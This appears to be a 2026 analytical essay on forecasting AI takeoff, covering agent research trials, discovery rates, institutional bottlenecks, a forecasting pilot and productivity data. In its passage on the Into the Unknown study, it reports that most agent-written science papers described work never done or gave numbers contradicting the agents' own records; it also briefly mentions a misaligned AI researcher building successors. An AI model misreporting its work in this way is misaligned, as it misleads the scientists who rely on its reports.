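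*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit to run experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

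The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the problem was not limited to Claude. Labs have released several stronger models since. The test shows a gap in mid-2026, but one round of testing cannot show that the gap is growing.

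A later test suggests that missing scores are not the only difficulty. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could measure their progress, so they seem to have lacked a good enough new idea. That fits Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments on problems where skilful use of known methods was enough.

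### From AI research to other sciences

Anthropic expects AI that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, and robotics to follow, perhaps quickly. The gains so far have been uneven. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* compared rates of public discovery in several fields.

Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. METR thought mathematics had sped up somewhat, though it wrote this before the autumn's wave of AI proofs. It found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a chess engine and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

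Software can easily check an improvement to an algorithm, so if easy checking were enough for AI to speed up progress, those seven efforts should have sped up too. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, or that some problems suit AI better than others. Labs may also be keeping their best improvements secret, in which case public records would miss the discoveries that matter most for AI progress.

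AI has done worse when scientists judge whole research papers. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories suggested unpublished follow-ups to existing work in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. That standard is strict, and some papers may have come close, but a more serious problem is that 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A scientist who has to check everything an agent reports will save much less time.

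### From cheap labour to fewer bottlenecks

If AI could do most intellectual work cheaply, people could put thousands of digital workers on whatever was holding up progress. They might design robots, plan factories or make drug trials more productive. Anthropic writes that companies can increasingly match others with ten times their staff, and that the ratio could eventually reach a hundred or a thousand.

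However, removing one bottleneck often exposes another. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and people could not patch them fast enough. Similarly, AI has increased the amount of code that programmers outside the labs produce far more than the amount of finished software they release.

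*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) suggests how much AI would add to the economy if it sped up existing tasks and nothing else changed. In its experiments with professional work, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. Ten such years would cut the time by more than half, but the estimated gain for the whole economy over the decade is about 20%, because AI helps with only some tasks and labour is only part of the cost of production.

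That estimate is based on an unchanged mix of tasks in the economy and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. Someone who expects rapid transformation would say it omits the most important effects. It is still a useful baseline, because anyone who predicts a much larger gain has to explain which new products or discoveries would produce the difference.

### Whether institutions set the pace

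Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their essay on 10 November 2026, the same day Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, to study AI progress and the obstacles to its use. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's abilities will.

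Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant a technology like electricity or the internet, which people adopt and control over time, not something like a separate species. AI could be normal in this sense and still pass Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI. Forecasters who share this view might therefore be confident that transformative AI will arrive, but expect it decades after a lab automates its research.

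Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They treat this as a problem to work on and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests, or whether regulators could work differently. Their argument allows for institutions to change, so a forecaster who accepts it also has to predict how quickly governments will reform them.

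People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that much of this delay consists of work AI could do, such as designing trials, finding patients, and writing and reviewing applications. If AI could do all white-collar work, as Lifland and colleagues think it may before 2028, it could do most of these tasks. It might also help people coordinate in new ways, as Anthropic suggests, and companies built around AI could replace slower ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers Narayanan and Kapoor more directly, suggesting that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if correct, that explanation is not evidence against the essay's argument.

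The reply is strongest for delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour, and weaker where the delay comes from waiting for something to happen or where people want a human to decide. Anthropic concedes this, citing elections and the long-term effects of drugs. It also says that recursive self-improvement would not by itself change industry, society or markets immediately, and that most people would feel change only as fast as the remaining bottlenecks allowed. Anthropic benefits when people expect AI to be powerful, so this concession deserves more weight than its hopes for robotics.

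Slow adoption of AI by institutions limits economic growth more than it limits harm. Lifland and colleagues worry that a lab might use a misaligned AI researcher to build its successors, or that China might steal the method for training an AI researcher. Either could happen without hospitals or ordinary firms adopting AI. A forecaster could therefore expect slow economic change and still think AI might become dangerous soon.

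### The 2025 forecasting pilot

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI progress was to accelerate and what would follow. One group had eight people with experience in machine learning research or in forecasting AI, and the other had ten superforecasters.

The study defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This requires much faster growth than tripling the yearly growth factor would give. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over the six years, and matching that in two years would take growth of a thousandfold a year.

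| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Both groups thought any acceleration was more likely to come from improvements made after a model's initial training than from faster growth in physical computing power. They also agreed that seeing AI beat people at day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many forecasters already expected this to happen by 2027. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5 when they supposed that AI had beaten researchers at month-long projects, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate.

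The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. For extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median forecasts were more than 36 times the superforecasters'. Supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it had arrived, and thought that physical limits, technical barriers and human intervention would prevent most of the upheaval.

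The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians mean little. METR calls the results suggestive. But the two groups nearly agreed about the labs and still disagreed widely about everyone else, which is a reason to forecast the labs separately from everyone else.

As Todd found, AI has since moved faster than most forecasters expected, and superforecasters were among the furthest off. That record is evidence against the superforecasters' 8% estimate, but much weaker evidence against their estimates below 0.5%, because someone can underestimate AI progress and still be right about how slowly society changes.

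Nobody has shown that a threefold acceleration has happened, but Anthropic may be closer to one than METR's estimate of a doubling suggests, because the pilot used an older and slower baseline. Until April 2024, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by 8.3 points a year. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, its recent pace of about 29 points a year would be 3.5 times as fast. This comparison is rough, since index points may not track effective compute and the faster pace has lasted only about a year. To count, the two years of growth would also have to begin by about the start of 2027.

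The research results give less support to a rapid acceleration. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did much worse than human researchers on questions that had taken months of human work. The newest models might do better, but AI does not yet appear to have succeeded at month-long projects, the scenario that led the superforecasters to raise their estimate.

### Freelance projects and output per hour

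AI's ability to do paid work is rising much faster than economic output. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figures it reported for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

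US output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau revised the figure on 8 December from the 2.1% reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, so the other three quarters averaged about 1.6%.

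The two measures are compatible. Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the third quarter ended, and even wide use of it might have a modest effect. Suppose projects like those on the index make up 5% of all work, and firms give AI every project at which it can match a professional. They would save 41% of that 5%, or about 2% of all labour, which is roughly one ordinary year's growth in output per hour. In practice they would save less, because they would have to find out which 41% of the results were good enough.

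*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects growth forecasts that differ enormously. The expectations for freelance projects in the table follow from each view's reasoning and are not published predictions.

| View | AI on freelance projects | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher) | Matches professionals on nearly all of them within a few years | 30% a year or more by the end of the decade |
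| Institutions set the pace (Kapoor and colleagues) | Keeps improving, more slowly on open-ended projects | Gradual gains as organisations adapt |
| Modest gains (Daron Acemoglu, an economist) | Firms find few projects worth automating | About 0.12 percentage points a year above trend |

At 30% a year, the economy would double about every two years and eight months. Acemoglu's figure would leave it about 1.2% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. The bureau's revision to a single year's growth was more than twice the yearly effect he forecasts, so confirming his forecast with ordinary statistics would take many years.

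The rise on the Remote Labor Index is some evidence against the view that AI would handle only narrow, easily checked tasks, since clients' projects are messier than most benchmarks. It does less to settle whether takeoff will be fast or institutions will slow AI's effects, because people on both sides expect abilities to improve quickly. Current growth in output per hour doesn't settle this either. People who expect a fast takeoff predict the explosion after AI has automated research, so ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with their view.

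The two views would imply different growth rates once AI could do nearly all remote projects. If output per hour were still growing by 2% or 3% a year two or three years after that, the obstacles would have to lie mostly outside AI, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. Growth above 5% for several years in a row would be more than twice the long-run average and hard to explain if organisations set the pace. A single strong quarter, such as the most recent one, is weak evidence for either view.

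Manufacturing would be a good place to look for AI's effects spreading from software to the physical world. There is no sign of this yet in US manufacturing output per hour, which fell by 0.1% over the past year. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with AI replacing labour, but the share can fall for other reasons, and the figures do not identify a cause.

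Economic data might also show no sign of a coming AI catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until that happens.

Tests of AI agents on research tasks could help distinguish between some of these views sooner than growth figures can. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations with newer models. If researchers started accepting the agents' papers in 2027, that would be strong evidence against a growing chasm, and the superforecasters' own answers imply that they should then consider a threefold acceleration more likely. It would be much weaker evidence about how soon hospitals or factories would change.
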